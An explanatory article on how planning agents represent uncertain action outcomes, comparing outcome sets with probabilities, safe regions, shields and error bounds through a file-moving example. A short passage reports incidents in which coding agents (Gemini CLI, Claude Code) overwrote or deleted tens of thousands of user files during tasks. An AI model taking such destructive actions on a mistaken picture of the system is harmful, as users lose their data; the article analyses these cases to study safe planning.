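# Outcome sets and calibrated probabilities in an agent's world model

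## What are outcome sets and outcome probabilities, and what does each let an agent guarantee?

An agent that plans needs a way to predict what its actions will do. This predictor is its *world model*, which may be a hand-written table of rules, a simulator or a trained neural network. Few real actions have only one possible result. *Planning Based on Model Checking* (2012), a set of lecture slides by Nau, gives the examples of a robot's gripper dropping its load and a road turning out to be closed. The model therefore has to represent several results for the same action. The two standard ways to do this are to list the results that may occur without giving their likelihoods, which is called an *outcome set*, or to give each result a probability.

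With outcome sets, an agent can prove that a plan never fails (a *worst-case guarantee*). With probabilities, it can also bound how often a plan fails (a *probabilistic guarantee*), which is often more useful because many worthwhile plans can fail. Both guarantees are proved only for the model, and establishing how well they hold outside it is a separate, harder problem.

### A file-moving agent

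Suppose a software agent must relocate 1,000 files from an old folder to a new one. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment: here, for each file, whether it sits in the old folder, in the new folder or nowhere. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. This agent has two for each file:

- "Move" is quick. Afterwards the file is relocated, unchanged or lost.
- "Copy, verify, delete" is slower. The agent copies the file, compares the copy with the original, and deletes the original only if the two match. Afterwards the file is relocated or unchanged. (A crash between the copy and the delete leaves two copies. The example counts that as unchanged, because the original is still in place.)

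Because an action here can have more than one possible result, the agent has to check what happened before it picks the next step. It therefore needs a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state, rather than the fixed sequence of actions that would be enough if every result were certain. For example, a policy might say "if the file is still in the old folder, copy, verify and delete it; if it is in the new folder, leave it alone". Planning researchers often use the word "plan" for policies too.

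Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, write F(a, s) for the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s. (FOND stands for "fully observable non-deterministic": the agent can always see which state it is in, but cannot foresee which outcome comes next.) For a single file in the old folder, the whole set model is two lines:

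F(move, old) = {relocated, unchanged, lost}
F(copy-verify-delete, old) = {relocated, unchanged}

For the probability model, suppose "move" relocates the file with probability 0.989, leaves it unchanged with probability 0.010 and loses it with probability 0.001. Suppose "copy, verify, delete" relocates it with probability 0.990 and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.010. These figures are invented, and the most important is the 0.001 chance of loss per move.

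A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. The definition in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) also includes a starting state and a reward function, though the file example doesn't need the reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The probabilities in an MDP are assumed to be known exactly, which Suilen and colleagues call a restrictive assumption. Robust MDPs relax it by letting the probabilities range over a set.

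The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability. Keeping only the supports from the probability model above gives back the two outcome sets. The probabilities can't be recovered from those sets, which don't include the 0.001. Nau describes a nondeterministic system as an MDP without the probabilities, and recommends this model when accurate probabilities aren't available or when calculating with them would itself introduce errors.

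### Strong plans, strong-cyclic plans and fairness

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of solution to planning problems where actions can have several outcomes. A *weak* plan has some chance of reaching the goal but doesn't guarantee it. For example, applying "move" once to each file is a weak plan for getting all 1,000 files into the new folder, because it works if every move succeeds.

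A *strong* plan reaches the goal in a bounded number of steps whatever outcomes occur. This agent has no strong plan for the goal "all 1,000 files are in the new folder", because either action may leave a file unchanged every time it is tried. *Principles of AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014) gives the example of hitting a coconut to break it. Each hit may fail, so no finite number of hits is certain to be enough. The agent does have a strong plan for a weaker goal, "I have tried every file once and lost none". It applies "copy, verify, delete" once to each file, stops after 1,000 steps, and gives the user a list of the files still in the old folder.

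A *strong-cyclic* plan may retry actions, and the goal remains reachable from every state the plan can lead to. Repeating "copy, verify, delete" on each file until it arrives is a strong-cyclic plan for relocating all 1,000 files. Repeating "move" doesn't qualify because a move can lose a file, and no action can bring it back.

A planner can work this out mechanically, without using probabilities. In the procedure Nau describes, it starts with every pairing of a state with an action the agent could take there. It removes any pairing that may lead to a state that is neither a goal nor covered by a remaining pairing, then removes the states from which the goal can no longer be reached, and repeats until nothing changes. In the one-file example, no action applies to a lost file, so "lost" has no pairing, and it isn't a goal. The planner therefore removes "move", which may lead there, and keeps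 "copy, verify, delete".

Retrying succeeds only if the bad luck eventually ends. This assumption is called *fairness*, and it means that an outcome that can occur will eventually occur if the agent keeps repeating the action in the same state. In *Plan aggregation for strong cyclic planning in nondeterministic domains*, Alford, Kuter and colleagues (2014) describe a fair execution as one that does not stay in a cycle forever if it has a possible way out. Nebel and Mattmüller instead express fairness through probability. Every outcome in the set has a probability greater than zero, and a strong-cyclic plan then reaches the goal with probability 1. They add that this is incompatible with treating the environment as an opponent, who could always avoid the helpful outcome. A strong plan does not depend on fairness, so it would succeed even against such an opponent.

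Fairness is a real assumption, and it can be false in quite ordinary ways. Suppose the disk that holds the new folder is full. Then "copy, verify, delete" leaves the file unchanged every time, and the agent retries forever. Every single result still lies inside the outcome set {relocated, unchanged}, so the agent loses nothing, but it never finishes either. (A better model would include free disk space in the state, and then the planner could see that retrying is hopeless.)

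### The two guarantees side by side

Here is what the agent can prove about three plans, first from the outcome sets alone and then from the probabilities.

| Plan | From outcome sets | From probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| "Move", once per file | May lose files, possibly all 1,000 | Loses at least one file with probability about 63% |
| "Copy, verify, delete", once per file | Loses no file; stops after 1,000 steps | Loses no file; leaves about 10 behind on average |
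| "Copy, verify, delete", repeated until each file arrives | Loses no file; all arrive eventually if outcomes are fair | Loses no file; all arrive with probability 1, after about 1,010 steps on average |

The 63% comes from multiplying the probabilities that each file survives its move. Each move preserves its file with probability 0.999. In the MDP, the chance of loss on each move does not depend on what happened to the other files, so all 1,000 files survive with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63. The average number of losses is one file, which could be an important one.

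Suppose the agent retries "move" on the files that stayed put, and let x be the chance that a given file eventually goes missing. The first move can lose the file, with probability 0.001, or leave it unchanged, with probability 0.010, which puts the agent back where it started. So x = 0.001 + 0.010x, which gives x ≈ 0.00101 per file and about a 64% chance of losing at least one file over the whole job. This is a simple case of the equation that Suilen and colleagues give for the probability of reaching a state, which averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

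If the user forbids any possibility of loss, the agent can choose using outcome sets alone. The set for "move" includes losing a file and the set for "copy, verify, delete" doesn't, so the agent chooses the latter. But outcome sets don't include probabilities, so they would also rule out "move" if its chance of losing a file were one in a trillion. At that rate, 1,000 moves would carry a total risk of about one in a billion, and most users would happily take the faster option.

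Probabilities can, and they also allow compromises. Suppose the user accepts a 1% chance of losing any files. Ten moves lose at least one file with probability 1 − 0.999^10, just under 1%, but eleven exceed the limit. So the agent may use "move" once on each of ten files, and must use the slow action for the other 990 and for any of the ten that are still in the old folder. Probabilities also limit how many tries the agent is likely to need, which fairness does not. After five tries at "copy, verify, delete" on each file, the chance that any of the 1,000 is still in the old folder is about one in ten million.

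### Chance, ignorance and calibration

The 0.001 describes chance in the process itself. Moves sometimes hit a glitch, and even an agent that knows the exact rate can't predict which moves will. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more data does not remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. For example, an agent that has watched only 200 moves and seen no loss can't tell whether the rate is 0.001 or 0.005, but it could after another 100,000 trial moves.

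*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it rains about 10% of the time. In the file example, when a calibrated model gives a move a 0.001 probability of losing the file, about one in every 1,000 such moves loses it.

A calibrated model's probabilities match actual frequencies on average, but they can be wrong for a particular kind of move. Suppose one move in ten is between disks and has a 0.01 chance of losing its file, while the other nine are safe. A model that gives every move a 0.001 chance of loss is then calibrated across all moves. But if today's 1,000 files all have to move between disks, the true chance of losing at least one is above 99.99%, while the agent still calculates 63%.

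### Guarantees about the model and guarantees about the world

Real move commands have more outcomes than the example's three. According to its manual page, GNU *mv*, the usual move command on Linux, normally renames the file, but copies it and removes the original when the destination is on a different file system. By default, it also replaces any file of the same name at the destination. A move can therefore relocate one file and destroy another, an outcome that {relocated, unchanged, lost} omits if the modeller considered only one file at a time.

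Gaps like this have already led to lost work. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported in July 2025 that Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI had tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. Its later moves reportedly overwrote all but one of the files. Microsoft's documentation for the Windows command *Move-Item* describes a related problem in which, if the destination folder is missing, the command turns the first item into a file with the folder's name. An agent whose model omits this outcome can prove its plan safe and still lose files. In Gupta's account, the assistant was also wrong about the current state, which the assumption of full observability rules out.

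The 63% figure relies on multiplying 0.999 by itself 1,000 times, which is correct only if the losses are independent. In the same incident they were not, because one missing folder ruined the whole batch. Suppose this happens to one batch in a thousand and moves are otherwise safe. Each move still has a 0.001 chance of losing its file, so the model's probability for each move is correct. But the chance that a batch loses any files is only 0.1%, and a batch that does may lose nearly all of them.

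"Copy, verify, delete" also depends on the agent's model. In September 2026, a developer wrote in a since-deleted Reddit post that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment, mistook junctions (links to folders elsewhere) for ordinary folders, and followed them into the live files. A link could also cause "copy, verify, delete" to lose the file in the file example, so the action's outcome set should have included "lost". Suppose the "new folder" is a link back to the old one, and the copying tool skips each file because it seems to be there already. Verification then compares the file with itself and passes, and the delete step removes the only copy.

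The no-loss proof holds in the real world if the model's outcome set always includes what actually happens. The 63% chance of losing a file is accurate if the real loss rate for these files is close to 0.001 and the losses are independent. If the rate is 0.002, the chance is about 86%. It isn't obvious which condition is easier to meet. An engineer who knows file systems well might list every outcome of a move but have no idea of the loss rate, or might forget about links. An agent that learns from experience can estimate the rate, but at a rate of 0.001 it has a 37% chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 moves, and might then leave "lost" out of its model.

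Which guarantees need only the list of possible outcomes, and how accurate do probabilities have to be for the rest? Are experts or data the better source for outcome sets, and which is better for probabilities? How can a model represent an agent's ignorance if it contains only sets, or only probabilities? How much of a safety claim still holds when a learned model's probabilities are wrong, and could the claim rest instead on prediction sets, which are outcome sets built from data to contain the true result at a chosen rate?

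## Which guarantees depend only on what can happen?

For some guarantees, whether an agent can meet them depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on their probabilities. This is true of never losing a file, and of transferring every file with probability 1, if the model has finitely many states and the agent can always see which one it is in.

### Computing the safe region

Nau's procedure for finding strong-cyclic plans makes two kinds of deletion: actions that may lead somewhere the plan doesn't cover, and states from which the goal is out of reach. An agent that only has to avoid failure needs just the first kind. Its *safe region* is the largest set of states in which it can stay forever, whatever outcomes occur, without entering a failure state. To compute the region, a planner does the following:

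1. Start with all the states that are not failures.
2. Delete every state in which each available action has some outcome outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, give this as an equation. If N is the set of non-failure states and F(a, s) the outcome set of action a in state s, the safe region is the largest set W for which

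W = N ∩ {s : some action a has F(a, s) ⊆ W}.

Such a W is a *fixed point*, since another pass would leave it as it is.

To see the passes at work, suppose the file-moving agent has a further option. It can hand a file to a background mover, which takes the file out of the old folder and can't be recalled. The mover either delivers the file or leaves the only copy in a temporary folder, which the system may clear before the agent fetches it. For one file, that makes five states:

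| State | Actions and their outcome sets |
|---|---|
| old | copy-verify-delete → {new, old}; move → {new, old, lost}; hand over → {queued}; leave alone → {old} |
| queued | wait → {new, temp} |
| temp | fetch → {new, lost} |
| new | leave alone → {new} |
| lost | (failure) |

The planner starts with {old, queued, temp, new}. The first pass deletes "temp", because its only action may lead to "lost". It keeps "queued", because both outcomes of waiting are still in the set when the pass begins. The second pass deletes "queued", because one of those outcomes, "temp", is no longer in the set. The third pass changes nothing, so the safe region is {old, new}.

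In "old", the agent may therefore copy, verify and delete the file, or leave it alone. It may not use "move", which can lose the file immediately, or hand the file over, which always succeeds but can lead to a loss two steps later. The planner used no probabilities, so the region would be the same whether fetching from the temporary folder lost the file half the time or one time in a trillion.

The result is easy to check. From any state in W, the agent has an action whose outcomes all lie in W, so it can stay there forever. From a state that the planner deleted in pass k, every action has some outcome that leads either to failure or to a state deleted earlier. So whatever the agent does, at most k unlucky outcomes in a row end in failure. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least p_min, the chance of failure is at least p_min^k. This bound may be tiny, but better planning can't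 bring the chance of failure below it. This is why, as *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes, an agent in an MDP that can avoid failure with probability arbitrarily close to 1 can also avoid it with certainty.

### Reaching a goal with probability 1

An agent can stay safe by leaving every file alone, but a strong-cyclic plan must also reach the goal. If outcomes are random, it does so *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1. This guarantee, too, depends only on which transitions are possible. Hart, Sharir and Pnueli proved an early version of this result in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, and Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2018) state it for planning in *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems*. When the goal is to arrive almost surely, a planner can therefore replace every distribution in an MDP with a uniform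 one over the same outcomes and get the same answer.

Suppose a plan keeps the agent within a set of n states, and the goal is reachable from each of them. From any of these states, some run of at most n outcomes leads to the goal, and that run has a probability of at least c = p_min^n, where p_min is the smallest nonzero probability of any outcome. So the chance that the agent still hasn't arrived after k blocks of n steps is at most (1 − c)^k, which shrinks towards 0 as k grows, however small c is. The exact probabilities affect only how fast the chance shrinks.

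Alford and colleagues prove a related result that depends only on the outcome sets. A strong-cyclic plan exists if every state the agent could get into has at least one path to the goal, even if that path requires luck. So only dead ends, such as a lost file, can rule out such a plan.

The argument fails when there are infinitely many states, because the probabilities may then have no lower bound above zero. Suppose a disk wears out, so that copying a file succeeds with probability 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. Every attempt can succeed, yet there is about a 29% chance that none ever does. For this reason, *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues, 2021), which covers planning for systems with continuous states, relies on an outcome only if its probability stays above some fixed positive number.

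Some of the probabilities are irrelevant even when the agent can't reach its goal with probability 1. The *value* of a state is the highest probability of ever reaching the goal from there under any policy. An *end component* is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can remain forever and can travel from any state to any other. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves that changing the probabilities of those actions, while keeping the same outcomes possible, doesn't change the value of any state in the model.

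For example, suppose a file is in one of two staging folders, A and B, and the agent can move it between them with "copy, verify, delete". An upload succeeds with probability 0.90 from A and 0.95 from B, and a failed upload destroys the file. The agent should upload from B, moving the file there first if necessary, so both folders have a value of 0.95. If each attempt to move the file worked only 1% of the time instead of 99%, the agent would need more attempts, but the value would still be 0.95. The upload probabilities do matter, because uploading leaves the end component.

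An agent that estimates probabilities by sampling can need fewer samples if it ignores the probabilities inside end components. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that this cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about 1.6 on a model of a Mars rover. It made no difference on their other benchmarks, which had no end components of more than one state.

Majumdar and colleagues describe how a planner combines the two kinds of calculation in a finite MDP. The planner first finds the states from which success has probability 1, using only the graph of possible transitions. It then maximises the probability of reaching one of those states, which requires the transition probabilities.

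### When the agent can't see the whole state

An agent often doesn't know which state it is in, so it has to plan from a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) study partially observable MDPs (POMDPs) in which the agent must reach a goal with probability 1 and a bad state with probability 0. A belief is *winning* if some policy achieves this when starting from that belief. They show that whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, the set of states to which it gives nonzero probability.

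Suppose the new folder might be a link back to the old one, in which case "copy, verify, delete" would lose the file. An agent that must guarantee the file survives has the same options whether it puts the chance of a link at 1% or 50%. If it can look up where the folder leads, it can do that first and then decide whether to copy the file. Otherwise, it must not use "copy, verify, delete".

The problem is hard even without the probabilities, because the number of possible supports grows exponentially with the number of states, although the method of Junges and colleagues handles models that have billions of them. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) still describes scaling as the difficulty, and improves efficiency by splitting a problem into submodels that share information.

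The result does not extend to whether an agent that sees nothing while it acts can get its chance of success arbitrarily close to 1, without having to reach 1. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (2011) gives an example where the agent can do this only if a certain transition has a probability x greater than 1/2. At x = 0.51 its chance of success can get arbitrarily close to 1, but at x = 0.50 it is at most one half, even though the possible outcomes are the same.

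### Shields

A planner can also use the safe region to protect an agent it doesn't otherwise control. A *shield* is a filter that blocks unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. Shields are particularly useful in reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns by trial and error will eventually try something harmful. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes two designs. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

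To build a shield with an absolute guarantee, the designer computes the safe region and allows exactly those actions whose outcomes all stay inside it. In the overview's example, a drone in a grid cell next to a building can fly north or east, but the wind may blow it into the building either way. The cell is therefore dangerous, however rare such gusts are. The overview's method starts from the failures and works backwards to find the other dangerous states, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Junges and colleagues build shields for partially observed models using only the graph of possible transitions. They don't need to know the probabilities or rewards, so the shield can be in place before the agent has learned anything.

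Sometimes no action is safe in every case, and then no such shield exists and the designer has to accept some risk.

A shield that allows some risk does need probabilities. The version in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows an action if the agent could still, by acting as safely as possible afterwards, keep the chance of failure within a given number of steps below a threshold. The overview uses a small example to show that the risks allowed this way can add up to more than the threshold. The same can happen with the files. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of losing any file over the whole job. One "move" adds a risk of 0.1%, and the agent could handle all the remaining files with "copy, verify, delete", so the shield allows the move. As long as nothing has gone wrong, the same reasoning applies to each later file. The shield therefore never blocks an agent that uses "move"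 for every file, even though that agent has a 63% chance of losing at least one.

A shield based on outcome sets can't accumulate risk over many steps, because adding up zero risk 1,000 times still gives zero. A shield that uses thresholds has to keep a running budget of risk to prevent this accumulation. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this for models whose probabilities are known only to lie in a set. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) starts from a known graph and estimates the probabilities while the agent explores.

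### Missing outcomes and impossible ones

An outcome set can be wrong by omitting something that may happen or by including something that can't. Let T(a, s) be the true set of outcomes and F(a, s) the set in the model.

Extra outcomes in the model do not undermine a guarantee that the agent avoids failure. Suppose the model's outcome set F(a, s) contains every true outcome in T(a, s), and perhaps others. In the safe region W, the agent takes only actions with F(a, s) ⊆ W. Since T(a, s) ⊆ F(a, s), the true outcomes also lie in W, so the agent never leaves it.

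The same holds for strong plans. We can label each state with the largest number of steps the plan might still need from there, according to the model. Every outcome the model allows for the planned action then has a smaller label than the state before it. The true outcomes are among these, so the agent still reaches the goal within the original maximum number of steps.

Omissions are a different matter. If T contains "lost" and F doesn't, the planner may keep an action that can lose the file, as it does with "copy, verify, delete" when the new folder is a link. Adding "lost" to the model blocks the action, and the agent can only leave the file where it is. If links are in fact impossible on this system, the extra outcome has cost the agent its only safe way of doing the job, but it hasn't cost the user any files. (Some omissions do no harm to safety. If a model leaves out an outcome that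 lies inside the safe region anyway, the agent can carry on from there.)

So a cautious modeller should include doubtful outcomes, but doing so can make it impossible to show that anything is safe. Brorholt and colleagues give an example with a point that circles a disc-shaped obstacle and never touches it. To get a finite model, they divide the plane into square cells and give each cell all the outcomes that any point in it could have. Some points in a cell next to a forbidden cell may end up in the forbidden one, so the planner deletes the whole cell. It then has to delete that cell's neighbours for the same reason, and so on until no cells remain. The model is still sound, since any cell that remained would be safe, but it can't be used to show that any position is safe. When they instead describe each position by its angle and its distance from the centre, the planner has no further cells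 to delete, because the distance never changes and the point stays within one ring of cells.

Including an impossible outcome in the model can make the agent too cautious, but it can also make a strong-cyclic plan fail. Suppose the model gives an action the outcomes {goal, stay}, which includes every outcome in the true set, {stay}. In the model, repeating the action is a strong-cyclic plan because the goal remains reachable after every "stay". If "goal" had any positive probability, the agent would reach it with probability 1, but since "goal" is impossible, the agent repeats the action forever.

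The proof fails because a strong-cyclic plan must meet two conditions. Every outcome must lead to a state that the plan covers, and from every such state some sequence of outcomes must lead to the goal. Adding impossible outcomes to the model can't hide a violation of the first condition, but it can make the second look true when it is false. A strong plan, which doesn't depend on fairness, doesn't have this weakness.

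A planner could avoid the problem by treating the environment as an opponent who picks the outcomes, but it would then reject every plan that depends on retrying, including those that work.

Majumdar and colleagues use two outcome sets for each action instead. The larger set must contain everything that can happen, and the planner uses it to show that nothing goes wrong. The smaller set must contain only outcomes that can happen, and the planner relies only on these for progress. They need both sets because each state in their model stands for a group of many real states. In one of their examples, the system can leave one state in a group but not another. The larger set includes leaving, but the smaller one doesn't, so the planner can't count on leaving.

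The full disk that makes the file agent retry forever is an example of this. "Old" covers both situations where the disk has room and situations where it doesn't. For "copy, verify, delete", the larger set is {new, old}, but "new" belongs in the smaller set only if the disk has room. Once the state includes free disk space, the agent regains its proof for the case where there is room. Adding outcomes to the larger set or removing them from the smaller one is safe, but too much of either leaves the planner with no plan. If the larger set contains every state and the smaller set contains none, the planner can't prove anything useful.

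### What outcome sets can't express

Even a perfect outcome set leaves out much of what an agent needs to choose well, including how likely each plan is to fail. Suppose the disk is too full for copying, and the agent has to choose between two move commands. One loses a file once in 1,000 times and the other once in five. Both have the outcomes {new, old, lost}, so a planner that uses only the sets has no reason to prefer the first.

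An agent could count how many faults must occur before a file is lost, and prefer the plan with the higher count. This rule is sensible if all faults are about equally likely, but otherwise it can mislead. For example, a plan that fails only after two independent faults, each with a 10% chance, fails 1% of the time, while a plan that fails after a single fault with a 0.1% chance fails a tenth as often.

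An agent also can't calculate an expected value from the set of possible outcomes alone. Suppose it can choose between two network routes, and a transfer takes one minute on either route when it is quiet and 60 minutes when it is busy. The first route is busy 1% of the time and the second 90%. The worst case is 60 minutes for both, but the averages are about 1.6 minutes and 54 minutes.

Outcome sets also can't show how long retrying will take, even when it is certain to succeed eventually. If each attempt works with probability p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, which could be two or two million. Differences in p matter more when a failure undoes earlier progress. For example, a 20-stage transfer might restart from the beginning whenever a stage fails. The agent then needs about 72 steps on average if each stage succeeds with probability 0.9, but about 2.1 million if that probability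 is 0.5. At one second per step, the transfer takes just over a minute on average in the first case and more than three weeks in the second. A planner working from the outcome sets would give the same proof for both, because the sets are identical.

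## How accurate must probabilities be for a probabilistic guarantee?

How accurate an agent's probabilities must be depends on how long the agent runs and how rare the failure is. If a job has a fixed number of steps, the error in its failure probability is at most the number of steps times the error per step. If the job has no fixed end, an error of a few in a million per step can make the failure probability wrong by a factor of nearly ten. Confusing a tiny probability with zero can even change the failure probability from 0 to 1.

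### Computing the probability of failure

Once the agent has fixed its policy, the only thing left to vary is chance. As Suilen and colleagues explain, the MDP then becomes a *Markov chain*, in which each state has a single distribution over next states. Let P(s, t) be the probability of going from state s to state t, and let fail(s, k) be the probability that an agent starting in s fails within k steps. If s is a failure state, fail(s, k) is 1. For every other state, fail(s, 0) is 0, and

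fail(s, k + 1) = Σ P(s, t) × fail(t, k), summed over all next states t.

Take the background mover, which either delivers a file or leaves it in a temporary folder. Suppose it delivers with probability 0.90. Fetching a file from the temporary folder succeeds with probability 0.79, puts the file back in the queue with probability 0.20 and loses it with probability 0.01. The recursion is then

fail(queued, k + 1) = 0.10 × fail(temp, k)
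fail(temp, k + 1) = 0.01 + 0.20 × fail(queued, k)

For a queued file, the chance of loss is 0 within one step, 0.001 within two and 0.00102 within four. The chance of ever losing it comes from solving the two equations together without the step counts, which gives fail(temp) = 0.01/0.98, or about 0.0102, and a tenth of that for fail(queued).

The equations for the probability that a failure ever happens can have more than one solution. If the agent leaves a delivered file alone, the equation for that state is fail(new) = fail(new), which any number satisfies. Su and Rosenblum (2013), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, take the smallest solution, which here is 0, the correct answer. Chen, Feng and colleagues, in *Perturbation Analysis in Verification of Discrete-Time Markov Chains*, first set aside every state that cannot reach the target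 (here, failure), which leaves only one solution. That step uses only the outcome sets, so even a numerical calculation relies on them.

### Errors over a fixed number of steps

A standard measure of the error in a distribution is its *total variation distance* from the true one. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is also the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. For example, if a model puts the loss rate of "move" at 0.0001 instead of 0.001, and adds the difference to the probability of "relocated", the distance is 0.0009.

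Suppose the model's distribution is within distance ε of the truth in every state. Two such distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε: take the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome, and they add up to at least that much. So we can draw a real outcome and a modelled one together in such a way that they match with probability at least 1 − ε. Now run the real system and the model side by side like this, from the same starting state. The chance that they match at every one of H steps is at least (1 − ε)^H, and if they do, either both have failed or neither has. The two failure probabilities therefore differ by at most

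1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same idea of overlap and shows that each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of it.

To know the risk of a 1,000-step job to within half a percentage point, a user needs Hε to be at most 0.005, so ε must be at most 0.000005. Measuring a loss rate near 0.001 that precisely takes tens of millions of trials. No better bound holds in general. If the model predicts no failures and every real step fails with probability ε, the gap between the predicted and real risk is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which here is 0.499 percentage points.

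A closely related result in reinforcement learning is the *simulation lemma*, which bounds the error in total reward instead of the error in failure probability. Kearns and Singh introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to work out how often an agent must visit a state before it can rely on its estimates there. Lobel and Parr give the standard bound over H steps as εH(H − 1)/2, if the reward per step is between 0 and 1 and the model has the rewards right. A job can fail only once, but an agent that takes one wrong turn can lose its reward at every later step, so this bound grows with the square of H.

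According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some researchers simulate only short runs in a learned model, of fewer than about ten steps, because of this growth. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a sign that a cleverer proof won't help much, and that improvements have to come from how the model is trained.

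If the agent also uses the model to choose its plan, it may pick one whose real risk is up to 2Hε above the lowest available, because the model may underestimate the chosen plan's risk by up to Hε and overestimate the safest plan's risk by as much.

The bound is often pessimistic because it includes harmless errors. Suppose the agent moves each file once, and the model gives a 0.020 chance that a file stays put instead of 0.010, with the chance of "relocated" lower by the same amount. This error doesn't change the risk of loss. But with ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, Hε is 10, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. An error matters only if it shifts probability between outcomes that differ in how likely they are to lead to failure.

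The direction of the error also matters. If the real loss rate is 0.0005 per move and the model uses 0.001, the agent calculates a 63% risk over 1,000 moves when the true risk is 39%. Its guarantee that the risk is at most 63% still holds. Underestimating the loss rate is the dangerous mistake. If the real rate is 0.001 and the model uses 0.0001, the agent reports a risk of 9.5% when the true risk is 63%.

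A user who sets a limit would be misled in the same way. With the correct rate, a 1% limit on the risk of losing any file allows ten quick moves. An agent with the wrong rate would allow 100, which carry a true risk of about 9.5%.

### Errors without a fixed number of steps

Many jobs run until something happens, and the bound Hε doesn't apply to them because there is no H. Suppose a transfer finishes in any given second with probability 10^-4, corrupts the file with probability 10^-6, and otherwise carries on. The chance x that it ever corrupts the file satisfies

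x = 10^-6 + (1 − 10^-4 − 10^-6)x,

so x = 10^-6/(10^-4 + 10^-6) = 1/101, or about 1%. If the chance of corruption is really 10^-5 per second, x is 1/11, or about 9%. Yet the model's distribution for each second was wrong by only nine in a million.

A time limit would have kept the error small. If the agent cancelled every transfer after 1,000 seconds, and cancelling posed no risk to the file, the two figures would be about 0.10% and 0.95%. The difference is slightly less than the bound Hε, which is 0.9 percentage points.

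Without the limit, the transfer lasts about 9,091 seconds on average. In each second, the model wrongly assigns "carry on" a probability of 0.000009 that should go to corruption. Because the model gives "carry on" a 1% chance of ending in corruption, each second's error lowers the predicted chance of corruption by 0.99 × 0.000009. Multiplying that by 9,091 gives 0.081, which is exactly the gap between the two answers.

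Su and Rosenblum measure this amplification with a *condition number*. It is the largest possible ratio between the change in the answer and the change in a distribution, in the limit of very small changes. For a single state, their formula amounts to multiplying two quantities:

- the expected number of times the agent takes a step from that state
- the difference between the highest and lowest failure probabilities among its next states

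For the transfer, the first is about 9,900 according to the model and the second is 1, because corruption has a failure probability of 1 and finishing has 0. So an error of one in a million can change the answer by about one percentage point. (Su and Rosenblum measure distance without the factor of one half, so the condition numbers in their paper are half as large as the ones here.)

A condition number can also be below 1. In one of their examples, a frog starts on any of four rocks with equal probability and hops between them at random. The probability that it reaches the fourth rock without landing on the third is 0.5. The condition number for hops from the first rock is 0.625, because the frog makes an average of 0.625 such hops before the outcome is settled. If 0.002 of the probability for those hops shifts from the third rock to the fourth, that 0.5 probability changes by 0.625 × 0.002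 = 0.00125.

Long runs can amplify errors even when no outcome is rare. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) uses the example of a random walk on a line that stops at either end. From the middle of a line with 201 positions, a fair walk reaches the left end first with probability 0.5. If each step goes left with probability 0.501, that rises to about 0.60, because the small bias accumulates over a walk that averages around 10,000 steps.

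The condition number describes only very small errors, so it can mislead when errors are larger. Chen and colleagues instead calculate the highest and lowest answers that any model within a given distance could produce. They treat the errors as an opponent's choices and solve the resulting problem by linear programming. This is efficient if each probability, or each state's distribution, has its own error limit. If all the states share one total limit, no efficient method is known.

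### Why rare failures need relative accuracy

In the transfer, f is the chance of corruption per second and g is the chance of finishing per second. The chance of ever corrupting the file is f/(f + g), which depends only on the ratio of f to g, so the effect of an error depends on its size relative to the probability. Adding nine in a million to f multiplies it by ten, from 0.000001 to 0.000010, and raises the risk from about 1% to 9%. Adding the same amount to g increases it by only 9%, from 0.000100 to 0.000109, and lowers the risk from 0.99% to 0.91%.

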